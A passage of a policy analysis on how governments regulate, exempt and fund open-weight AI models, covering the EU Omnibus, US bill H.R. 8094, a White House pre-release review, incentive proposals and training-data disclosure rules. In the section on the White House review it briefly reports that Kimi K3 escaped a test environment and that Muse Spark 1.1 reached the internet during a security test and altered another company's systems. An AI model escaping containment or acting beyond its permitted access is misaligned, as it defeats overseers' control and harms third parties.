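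The Omnibus also added a ban with no exception for open releases. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market if it is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the ban to negotiations between governments and the European Parliament; the Commission had not proposed it.

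Open developers get some allowance for what they can't control. When people misuse a system, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. Safeguards also only have to withstand misuse that doesn't involve "significant technical modification". The Omnibus doesn't settle whether fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals counts as significant, which is an important question for open developers.

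### The American bill that leaves "fully open-source" undefined

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write disclosure rules within a year. Developers would have to publish a summary of where their training data came from and how they collected it, and broadly describe its size and composition. They would also have to disclose the computing power they used, the model's known risks, and its test results on subjects ranging from medicine to biological weapons.

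The rules would cover a developer whose model meets any of these conditions:

- It performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or similar interests.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

The bill's exemption is a single sentence: "A fully open-source model is exempt from the regulations". The bill defines eleven terms, including "minor" and "senior", but not "fully open-source". Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) predicts a dispute over the phrase when the FTC writes its rules.

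If publishing weights is enough to qualify for the exemption, Qwen and DeepSeek models would be exempt from a law about training data without their developers disclosing any. If the FTC required the data itself, the exemption would cover only models like OLMo, whose developers already disclose more than the bill requires.

The wording favours a narrow reading of the exemption. "Fully" suggests more than releasing weights, and the threshold for monthly downloads would have little purpose if every downloadable model were exempt. But a narrow exemption would excuse hardly anyone, because OLMo models are unlikely to reach 10 million downloads a month and most fully open models are small enough to fall outside the bill anyway. The exemption matters mainly for popular open-weight models, whose training data the public knows least about.

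The exemption is also broader than the EU's. An exempt developer would not have to provide a data summary, and it would stay exempt even if its model became dangerous. A fully open model that was good at designing pathogens would meet the first condition for coverage, but its developer would still not have to publish the test results. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Representative Don Beyer, the bill's sponsor, said, "We're trying not to be Europe with the heavy-touch EU AI Act".

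A simple fix would be to exempt developers only from duties they have already met by publishing. The bill comes close to this, because it directs the FTC to let developers comply by including the required information in a model card or similar document. A developer like Ai2 could then satisfy the rules with little extra work, and the FTC wouldn't have to decide who is "fully" open.

Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 26 March 2026 with Republican Mike Lawler and fellow Democrat Sara Jacobs. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) showed no further action by late August.

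### The White House review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified benchmark for advanced hacking abilities. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and it ruled out compulsory licensing.

The administration finished the details in August but did not publish them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the review covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. The White House had not commented on the exclusion of open models. Tech Brew suggests that officials saw little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone can remove, and that they wanted American companies to publish more models to compete with Chinese ones.

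In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects to treating open models more lightly because they pose the same kinds of risk as closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, much as closed models from American companies had. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less because its weights would be open.

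MacCarthy gives two answers to the argument that a review would be pointless. First, people can strip safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation, and nobody takes that as a reason to leave the safeguards out. Second, the government could enforce a ban on an open model that failed the review. Most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, and US law covers both. Determined criminals might still find a copy, but MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which he thinks works despite the same objection. He proposes cooperating with China on copies hosted abroad.

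Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exclusion in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a closed developer controls one version of its model, so the government can test what customers will use. Once a developer publishes weights, other people make thousands of variants. A test of the original could be out of date within days, yet users might still take it as a sign of government approval. Oktenli adds that compulsory testing would favour large companies, and he would rather test complete systems, including the tools and permissions they have when deployed.

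His point about outdated tests is good for safeguards but much weaker for capabilities, which the benchmark measures. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it worse at hacking. If anything, the ease of removing them is a reason to test the model with its refusals switched off, and to do so before release, while the developer can still decide against releasing it. Fine-tuning and better tools can add abilities later, so passing the test would never guarantee that a model is safe, but a model that is already dangerous when tested won't become safe because somebody modifies it.

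In comparing open models with closed ones, MacCarthy also overlooks that a closed provider can refuse a fine-tuning job or cut off a customer, while the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither. This difference makes open models harder to protect, which supports his conclusion better than his own argument does.

How much the review burdens small developers depends on how free they are to decline it. MacCarthy thinks the threat of export controls makes it voluntary in name only. If he is right, Oktenli's worry about cost is partly justified. The government could address that worry by reviewing only models above a capability threshold, whoever made them. Oktenli wants open developers to publish reproducible capability tests and information about their training, so he and MacCarthy disagree less about disclosure than about who should do the testing.

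### An antitrust safe harbour in exchange for weights

The other exemptions reward developers for what they have already published. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that labs that keep their best models closed get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

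Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The Sherman Act, as quoted in Lawfare, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". An agreement to share information about attacks could be legal, but an agreement to delay a dangerous model might look like rivals restricting supply. Felstead (2025) lists output restrictions, the division of markets and information sharing as the main legal concerns, and argues that these concerns may deter cooperation that would make AI safer.

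Some evidence suggests that labs do fear antitrust law. According to Just Security, employees of leading labs often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason the labs don't cooperate more. The two federal antitrust agencies added to these worries in late 2024 by withdrawing their 2000 guidance on collaboration between competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Lawfare suggests that antitrust fears may explain the limit.

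The bargain costs the treasury nothing. It targets companies that otherwise wouldn't publish comparable models, so it should change more decisions than a prize that Meta or NVIDIA could collect. Another advantage is that models are evaluated before they are released. Gupta, Fuller and Speer hope that regular releases would let developers plan around American models, and that competition between hosting companies would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

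It is less clear whether the labs would accept. The safe harbour would have to be worth more to a lab than the sales the lab would lose, and its value depends on other labs joining, since a company can't cooperate alone. Labs might also meet the bargain's terms with weak models unless somebody defines "capable" carefully.

A more serious problem is that the public wants labs to cooperate on security as well as release their weights. If that cooperation prevents theft or accidents, a government that offers the safe harbour only in exchange for open weights would be withholding something useful. A lab that refused the terms would keep both its weights and its security findings to itself. The bargain looks better if labs want the safe harbour mostly to protect their profits, for example by making it harder for rivals to distil their models.

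The brief's summary does not mention training data. The proposal calls for weights, a schedule and an evaluation, so a lab could meet its terms without disclosing anything about what it trained on.

### The case against exemptions

Atkinson argues that the law should not treat open models more lightly. He accepts that they are useful to researchers, who can repeat experiments on an unchanging model, study its inner workings, and check whether test questions were in its training data. But he denies that these benefits excuse conduct that would be unlawful for a closed developer. Copying a book without permission, breaking a website's terms or exposing personal information does the same harm whether or not the developer later gives the model away. The harm can be greater if the developer also publishes the data, because other people then hold copies that nobody can delete.

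Atkinson thinks people confuse open-source development with scientific research, when many open developers measure themselves against commercial rivals and feel the same pressure to cut corners. He also finds it circular to argue that more openness will solve the problems that open models cause. He would allow a safe harbour for non-commercial research, but only for those who strictly meet defined criteria.

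This argument is weak against the EU's exemption, because open developers must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. It is stronger against H.R. 8094, which wouldn't excuse anyone from copyright or privacy law either, but could leave violations hidden if the FTC interpreted "fully open-source" loosely.

One defense of lighter rules is that compliance costs fall hardest on small developers, as Oktenli argues. But lighter rules for open models also benefit large companies such as Meta and Alibaba, and a government that wants to protect small developers can exempt them by size. H.R. 8094 already offers small and new businesses extra help and a three-month grace period.

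Another answer, from the industry letter on open weights in the copy posted by Microsoft (2026), is that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that open ones let many teams find and fix weaknesses. This is a fair argument against banning open models, which MacCarthy also opposes, but it does little to show that their developers should be exempt from a safety test or a copyright rule.

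The best argument against Atkinson's approach is the Open Source Initiative's argument that developers who disclose their data bear the legal risk. His approach would keep that imbalance for every developer his research exception doesn't cover.

Even the research exception could be awkward for open developers. If "non-commercial" refers only to the developer, a non-profit could train a model under the safe harbour and let companies profit from it. If it refers to users as well, the developer would need a licence that forbids commercial use, and under the Commission's guidelines a model with such a licence would lose its exemption in the EU.

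## What do governments fund, buy or promote to get open models?

Legal exemptions mostly save developers paperwork, but governments can also offer them money, computing power, scientific data or customers. The United States has two programmes of this kind, one for open-weight models and one for fully open models, and members of Congress and others have proposed more. The Chinese state also invests in AI companies, but there is little sign that the investment depends on whether they publish anything.

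| Programme or proposal | What developers get | What they must open | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Open Models Initiative (US) | Scientific data, realistic tasks, expert testing | Weights, technical report, demonstrations | Model still in preparation in early September 2026 |
| National Science Foundation and NVIDIA award to Ai2 (US) | $152m in money and equipment | Weights, data, code | More fully open Olmo models |
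| H.R. 10152 (US bill) | Official promotion, help with barriers | An American "open" model | Passed a subcommittee |
| House chairmen's proposals (US) | Federal computing, government customers | Weights | Not adopted |
| Chinese state investment | Equity, subsidised computing | No known general condition | Continuing |
| Advance market commitment (US proposal) | Payment on delivery | Weights of a model that meets set criteria | Not adopted |

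### The Energy Department's model for science

The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August 2026 to produce open-weight models for scientific research. The initiative is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Arcee AI, the startup that developed the Trinity models, is building the first model, Genesis-Science-1.

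Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a model for long computing projects. In such a project, a scientist may inherit an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and conflicting logs, and have to decide what to try next. Arcee will train the model in "workbenches" that recreate these situations, including the original code, data, tools and failed attempts. The model has to carry a project from plan to report, recover when a tool breaks, and leave a record that another researcher can check.

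Arcee finds the computing power, collects the training data, trains the model and releases it. Scientists at the national laboratories supply material, define the tasks, design the tests and check the results. The announcements mention no payment to Arcee and don't promise time on the department's supercomputers. The department is also inviting other organisations to offer extra capacity for training and testing. So the government seems to contribute mostly data and expert labour, which are hard for a startup to get elsewhere, since the logs of a laboratory's failed simulations, for example, aren't for sale.

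The U.S. Department of Energy also wants the weights for its own use. *About Genesis-Science-1* says laboratories may need to keep one version of a model for years and adapt it to a narrow field. They can do both without the training data, which may explain why the department is vague about the data.

The launch announcement and the initiative's website differ on what the department expects from developers who offer it open-weight models. The announcement calls for "transparent provenance with training data and evaluation procedures developed through this initiative". The website, which Argonne National Laboratory hosts, asks only for "transparent provenance" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The longer wording could mean either that developers must be open about where their training data came from or that the initiative itself will develop the data and the tests. Neither reading clearly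 requires developers to publish the data. The shorter wording doesn't mention data, and a developer could arguably satisfy it by naming who trained the model and which earlier model they started from.

The department is more specific about the release of Genesis-Science-1, which will include the weights, a technical report, a public workbench and demonstration material. It doesn't list training data or training code, so Zingg and colleagues would probably class the model as open-weight only. The workbench may at least show outsiders what some of the training tasks looked like. The release could qualify for the lowest class of the Linux Foundation's framework if Arcee adds evaluation results, short summaries of the model and data, and an unrestricted licence. The announcements don't name a licence.

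The reproducibility that the department and Arcee promise mostly concerns the scientific work done with the model. The software that runs Genesis-Science-1 will record the prompts, code changes and datasets used in each project, so that another scientist can repeat the analysis. But the promised release wouldn't allow anyone to repeat the model's training.

The department could probably publish some of the data. Its own material has to pass a release review before Arcee can use it, although passing that review doesn't necessarily clear it for the public. Data from outside contributors would be harder to publish, because each contributor sets terms for how others may handle it. Arcee's general training text may raise the same copyright problems that other developers face.

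The first call for data closed on 14 August, a week after the launch, and successful applicants had two weeks to deliver their data. Those who supplied example tasks and tests had until 14 September. In return, contributors get early access to the model and a credit in the technical report. In early September the department still referred to the model as forthcoming.

Arcee already publishes the weights of all its models, so the programme deserves little credit for the decision to release this one. The programme can make an open model more useful to scientists, which may well be worth the department's effort. But Arcee's release is not evidence that data and expert help would persuade a company like OpenAI or Anthropic to open a model.

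Not all of the administration treats open models as a priority. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported within two weeks of the launch that a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security leaves out open-weight AI.

### Public money for fully open models

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, awarded Ai2 $75 million to build fully open models for science. NVIDIA added $77 million, including computing equipment. Ai2 was to publish training data and code along with the weights, so the award buys far more disclosure than the Genesis initiative does.

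Ai2 has continued to publish on these terms. It released Olmo 3 with its training data in November 2025. That month The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, called Ai2 an "open-source leader" whose models were fully open but mostly small. (Nathan Lambert, who started the campaign, has worked at Ai2.)

It is hard to tell how much of this the award caused, because Ai2 published fully open models before it had the money and would probably have kept doing so. The award should help Ai2 train larger and better models, since training is what it struggles to afford. The award's size limits that effect, though. NVIDIA's own $26 billion plan for open-weight models is about 170 times the size of the whole award.

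A grant suits a developer like Ai2, which needs the money before training because it has no investors to fund the work in the hope of a later reward. The government takes the risk that the models turn out badly, but Ai2's record makes it unlikely that the results will stay secret. Switzerland's public universities built the fully open Apertus under a similar arrangement. A company that sells closed models would need a much stricter contract, because it could gain a lot by taking the money and releasing as little as the wording allows.

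### A bill to promote American open models

Congress is considering a much cheaper measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), which Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced on 27 August 2026. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), the bill's official purpose is to have the Commerce Department promote the use of American open models.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to using open models, work with American companies and startups, and develop policies to help them compete, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks to personal and company data, censorship, weak safeguards, and help with chemical, biological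 or nuclear weapons. It would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on cost, capabilities, performance and adoption.

Evans' office doesn't mention grants, purchases or computing time. An official comparison could be good publicity for a developer whose model does well, and removing a barrier could win it some customers. But the hypothetical developer in the earlier example needed more than $32m before publishing its weights made financial sense. Promotion alone is unlikely to be worth that much, so the bill would mostly help companies that have already decided to publish.

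Evans' office describes a "qualified open model" as one that US persons have developed and made available. Models from "covered nations", or from entities they control, don't qualify. His office doesn't explain how much of a model must be public for it to count as open. If releasing the weights is enough, the Commerce Department would be promoting Meta and NVIDIA alongside Ai2, and developers would have no new reason to disclose their data.

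A model's nationality is hard to judge too, because so many large American releases are adapted from Chinese models. If a startup in California fine-tunes Qwen, a US person has developed the new version, but Alibaba did most of the work. If the Commerce Department counted such models, it would be promoting Chinese technology under American names, but if it excluded them, it would have far fewer models to recommend.

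The House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade passed the bill on 1 September, five days after Evans introduced it, and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. It was one of a dozen bills on the agenda that day (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, 2026). The bill's chances of passing this year look poor. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

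### Federal computing and federal customers

Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the US government to do more than promote open models. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China published the findings of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined whether US strategy gives companies an alternative to expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. They concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at the price and performance customers want.

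The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the Republicans mainly want the administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. They also want the president to direct government agencies to use these developers' products, which they think would make private companies more confident in the products. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the other recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

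It makes sense for governments to offer computing because it is one of the largest costs of training a model. It would most help startups that have good researchers but can't raise the money for processors. However, a long training run on a national laboratory's supercomputer would delay other users' work, such as climate or fusion simulations.

The chairmen want to help companies that develop open-weight models, but many of these companies also develop closed ones. Unless the agreement requires a developer to release the model it trains on federal computers, the developer could publish a weak model to qualify and use the computers to train a better one that it keeps closed. The agreement would also be a convenient place to require disclosure of training data, because the developer needs the computers before it can start and the government can still refuse access.

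Purchasing is harder to use as an incentive, because the weights are free. An agency that adopts an open-weight model pays to have it hosted, adapted and kept secure, but the money may go to a cloud company that had no part in making the model. If publishing its weights also brought the invented developer $35m of profit from government contracts, it would publish without any cash reward. If the agencies bought the same services from Amazon, the developer would still be $32m short.

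Hedlin proposes a narrower preference, under which the agencies that benefit most from running and customising their own models would favour secure, high-performing American open-weight models over closed ones. This is easier to defend than a general instruction to buy open models, because these agencies have a practical use for the weights. An agency that only wants a good chatbot might pay more or get worse answers if it had to avoid closed models.

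The proposed ban on Chinese models would reward American developers whether or not their models are open, which limits how much it would promote openness. A contractor that has to give up Qwen could switch to NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron or to a closed model from OpenAI. If American open-weight models are worse value, as the chairmen believe, many contractors would probably choose the closed model.

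The recommendation closest to disclosure is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. It could reveal that an American product contains a Chinese model. It might also reveal something about training data, depending on what the government counts as a component.

### What the Chinese state pays for

In the foreword to their report, the House Homeland Security Committee chairman and a fellow chairman write that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They blame this state support for part of the price gap, but they also accuse Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models through fraudulent accounts.

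TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026) provides independent evidence of the investment. It reports that 01.AI, a Chinese AI company, raised hundreds of millions of yuan (about $30 million at the low end) from state-backed investors. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how state-backed money is changing the way Chinese technology companies get funding, and the resulting debate over risk and innovation.

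But Chinese labs can draw on only about a tenth of the funds available to their US counterparts, according to Yap (2026) in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study of 13 listed companies, Rhodium Group projects that the companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure this year, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres. The companies rely mainly on equity and bank loans. Rhodium expects that even a more aggressive state investment drive would concentrate on chips rather than frontier labs.

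Chinese labs could still be receiving generous subsidies. State funds can buy equity, and the state owns most of China's large banks, so a share issue or a loan may contain public support that is hard to see from outside. But the Rhodium figures make it hard to believe that the labs publish weights simply because they have more government money than they can use.

Investment rewards openness only if a company would get less of it by staying closed, and buying shares doesn't usually work that way. A state fund that owns part of a lab may even prefer that the lab charge for its models, because that makes the fund's shares worth more. The chairmen point to signs that labs could become less open while the support continues. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced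 models.

China does encourage openness as a matter of policy. The State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", a phrase the chairmen quote. In its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, the council also asks for better incentives for open-source contributions and encourages universities to count such contributions towards students' credits and academics' achievements. These incentives depend on publishing, but they seem small beside the investments, and the university ones reward individuals rather than companies.

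General support and a reward for openness may be harder to tell apart in practice, because a lab with state shareholders and subsidised computing has good reason to follow official guidance even when no contract requires it. But an American programme that copied the investments would not automatically produce open models, because Alibaba and others have commercial reasons to publish that have little to do with subsidies.

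### Paying only for a finished model

Hedlin's advance market commitment is the most ambitious of the American proposals. It would work roughly like this:

1. The government announces objective criteria, including performance and safety, and the sum it will pay for an American open-weight model that meets them.
2. Labs use the promise to raise money from private investors.
3. They train their models at their own risk.
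4. The government pays the labs whose models meet the criteria. It takes no shares in them, which Hedlin thinks would preserve competition and limit conflicts of interest.

Whether a lab takes up the offer depends on its chance of success. Let C be the cost of building the model, S the revenue the lab expects from services such as hosting, p the probability that it collects the payment, and R the payment. Ignoring interest and the investors' dislike of risk, the project is worth funding if:

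p · R + S > C

As an invented example, suppose the model costs $2 billion, the lab expects $600 million from services whether or not it wins, and it has a 50% chance of meeting the criteria. The payment must then exceed $1.4 billion / 0.5, or $2.8 billion. If investors see only an 80% chance that a future Congress will honour the promise, the chance of being paid falls to 40% and the payment must exceed $3.5 billion. A smaller payment would therefore be enough if Congress had already set the money aside than if it only promised to find it later.

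A grant of $1.4 billion would close the same gap. The government would pay the grant whatever happened, whereas it would pay the $2.8 billion commitment only half the time, so the average cost is the same. The commitment moves the risk of failure to investors, who will want to be paid for bearing it, so it is more expensive in practice. In return, investors, with their own money at stake, decide which labs are likely to succeed, and they are probably better at it than a grants office.

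Hedlin also proposes that closed labs sell distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers could legally train on the best models' outputs. If the rights were cheap enough, this would lower C and therefore the payment needed. But closed labs might not want to sell them to a future competitor.

The most obvious objection is the cost, which Hedlin puts at tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion commitment would be about 130 times the award to Ai2 and, at $3.5 billion per model, would buy five models. Users would keep those models, but better ones might replace them within a year or two. The total also depends on how many labs can win. If the government pays every lab that passes, its bill has no upper limit. If the labs share a fixed sum, each has to guess how many others will pass, and that uncertainty will make the promise worth less to investors.

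I think the criteria are a harder problem than the cost, because the government has to set them before anyone trains the model. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for other capabilities, open models could match today's best closed model in less than a year without any subsidy, so a target set at that level would be too easy. The government could instead ask for a model within, say, three months of the frontier. But then a lab could build exactly the model it had planned and get nothing because OpenAI had just released a much better one. Investors dislike that uncertainty, which the commitment is meant to reduce.

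Labs could also train their models specifically to pass the test. The best-known advance market commitment, for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, partly avoided this problem by tying payment to demand. Donors pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of doses for poor countries, so a manufacturer would have earned nothing from a vaccine that nobody ordered. Open-weight models have no obvious equivalent measure of demand, because users don't buy the weights and a developer could easily inflate its download count if billions of dollars depended on it. Secret tests would be harder to game, but they would also make it harder for investors to judge a lab's chances of passing.

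With the commitment, officials don't have to pick a winner in advance, as they do with a grant. But the criteria still favour some companies. A high standard suits those that can spend $2 billion before seeing any return, such as Meta and NVIDIA, which are also the most likely to publish without a reward. A lower standard would let in smaller labs, but the government might then pay for models similar to ones anyone can already download. The government could exclude large companies, but that would also be a way of choosing winners.

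Hedlin doesn't propose that labs publish their training data. The invented developer in the earlier example wanted $23m more to disclose its data as well as its weights, which is little compared with a payment of several billion dollars. But a frontier lab's legal exposure could be far larger, and the lab may be the only one that knows how large.

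## What counts as disclosing training data, and why do developers avoid it?

Training data disclosure means telling the public what a developer trained its model on. The developer can publish the whole dataset or just a page describing it as "publicly available" text. The table ranks the usual forms of disclosure by how much a reader can check.

| Form | What a reader can check | What stays hidden |
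|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | Whether it contains a given book, person or test question, and how well the developer filtered it | Little, if the developer also gives the proportions it used |
| Pointers to the sources | The same, while the originals survive unchanged | Anything that someone has since deleted or edited |
| Source-by-source list | Which collections and websites the developer used | Which works it took from them |
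| Short summary | Broad types of content, languages and rough size | Nearly every individual source |

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer copied her book. If the developer releases the full dataset, she can search it for a sentence from her book. A list of sources might show that the developer used a well-known collection of pirated books, and she can check elsewhere whether that collection includes hers. A summary that just mentions "fiction" doesn't help her. Even with the full dataset, she can't confirm that the developer trained on nothing else, so all of these forms of disclosure depend partly on the developer's honesty.

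### Why pointers decay

A list of web addresses is small, and publishing it doesn't republish anyone's work, but the developer doesn't control the pages, which can change or disappear. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared a decade later. If pages disappear at a steady rate, that is about 4.7% a year, and a list would lose about 13% of its pages in three years. That estimate excludes pages that still exist but have changed.

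The losses are also selective, because rights holders target the material they object to most, as happened with the books in RedPajama. A researcher who rebuilds such a dataset later may get a version that lacks the disputed material the developer used.

Rebuilding a dataset is also laborious. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes downloading images for the Swiss model from web addresses in public datasets. Some led to sites on security blacklists, and internet providers blocked an IP address that the supercomputing centre shared with unrelated projects. The team paused the downloads and built a filter, which then rejected fewer than one in 10,000 of the web addresses.

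Pointers last longer if they lead to a dated copy. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, labels each release, so naming the release is much more useful than naming Common Crawl alone. A developer can also publish a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text, for each document. Readers can use the hash to confirm that a page hasn't changed, but they can't use it to recover a missing page.

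### What the EU requires

The AI Act's duty to publish a summary of a model's training content took effect in August 2025 and applies to open-source models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage of training.

Developers have filled it in very differently. The table compares the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

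| Field | What the template requires | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | About 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one | 18 names and a link to the full list | Common Crawl, with no version |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | None | "Other", with a note on partnerships |
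| Other private data | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | None | Yes, with a general description |
| Crawled websites | Crawler names, dates and the largest domains | "Yes", with no details | GPTBot, 2013 to 2026, with types of site instead of domains |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which products | None | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | "Yes", with no details | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others |
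| Opt-outs | How the developer respects them | Removes sites that opted out, even from old crawls | Crawler follows site owners' instructions |
| Illegal content | Measures to remove it | Filters for toxic text | Several methods that it "may" use |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the developer's public data of that type, such as text or images. The form also requires developers to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled themselves, ranked by amount of content. A developer that took text from a million domains would list 100,000. (Small companies can stop at 5% or at 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.) The novelist's own website would probably be too small to appear. OpenAI's list of categories, such as "legal and government resources", doesn't seem to meet the form's requirements.

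The disclosure gap is bigger for web text taken from Common Crawl. The Commission treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it has to name the archive but not the sites in it. If the developer also leaves out the version, nobody can look up which pages it used.

The European Commission deliberately lets developers keep some details secret. To protect trade secrets, it doesn't require them to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources. It requires very little about licensed data, because the rights holders already have a contract. It recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site. The AI Office will check whether a developer's summary is complete, but won't check for specific works.

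Providers were slow to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. They also built a scoring method with 242 measures, which the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin uses to grade summaries. In the week after fines became possible, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The lab has since found 80 summaries and thinks another 46 models need one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

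The threat of fines probably greatly increased the number of summaries, but it hasn't made them very informative. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 gets a D+ for both. Small developers of fully open models hold most of the top places, led by Pleias, a French company with an A+ for both.

### What California requires

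California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that Californians can use. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) records. The topics include the data's sources, its collection dates, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

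California's rules require more direct answers about copyright and personal information than the EU form, where developers mostly describe both in general terms. But California doesn't require a list of domains, and a developer can write a high-level summary that reveals little. The EU form should be more useful to someone looking for a particular source, if developers fill it in properly. Like the EU, California makes no exception for open models.

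Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law is too vague and forces it to give away valuable data without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a policy group's guide to the case, expected an opinion later in 2026.

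### How Apertus handled its data

Apertus shows how much a developer can disclose when it plans to from the start. Its makers, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre, released version 1.5 in July 2026. They published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, filtering and training code, and a spreadsheet listing the version and licence of every dataset.

The Apertus team trained only on datasets that anyone can download. It published its fine-tuning mixture and the datasets it had compiled itself, but readers have to get most of the datasets from their original providers. Much of Apertus's "open data" therefore consists of references to datasets, though these are fairly reliable because they name versions.

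Apertus's training data excludes data whose licence bans commercial use, allows only research, or requires derived works to carry the same licence. But a dataset's licence doesn't necessarily cover the pages inside it. FineWeb-2, a major source of text for Apertus, has an open licence, yet it consists of filtered Common Crawl pages, and many of their authors never agreed to an open licence. The Commission warns in its form that material can be freely available and still be subject to rights.

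Apertus relies on opt-outs for such pages. EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. Website owners often reserve it in robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated programs should not visit. If a site had blocked any of the common AI crawlers by January 2025, the team also removed its pages from older crawls dating back to 2013. Schlag (2026), one of the project's leads, reports that opt-outs removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the data in other languages.

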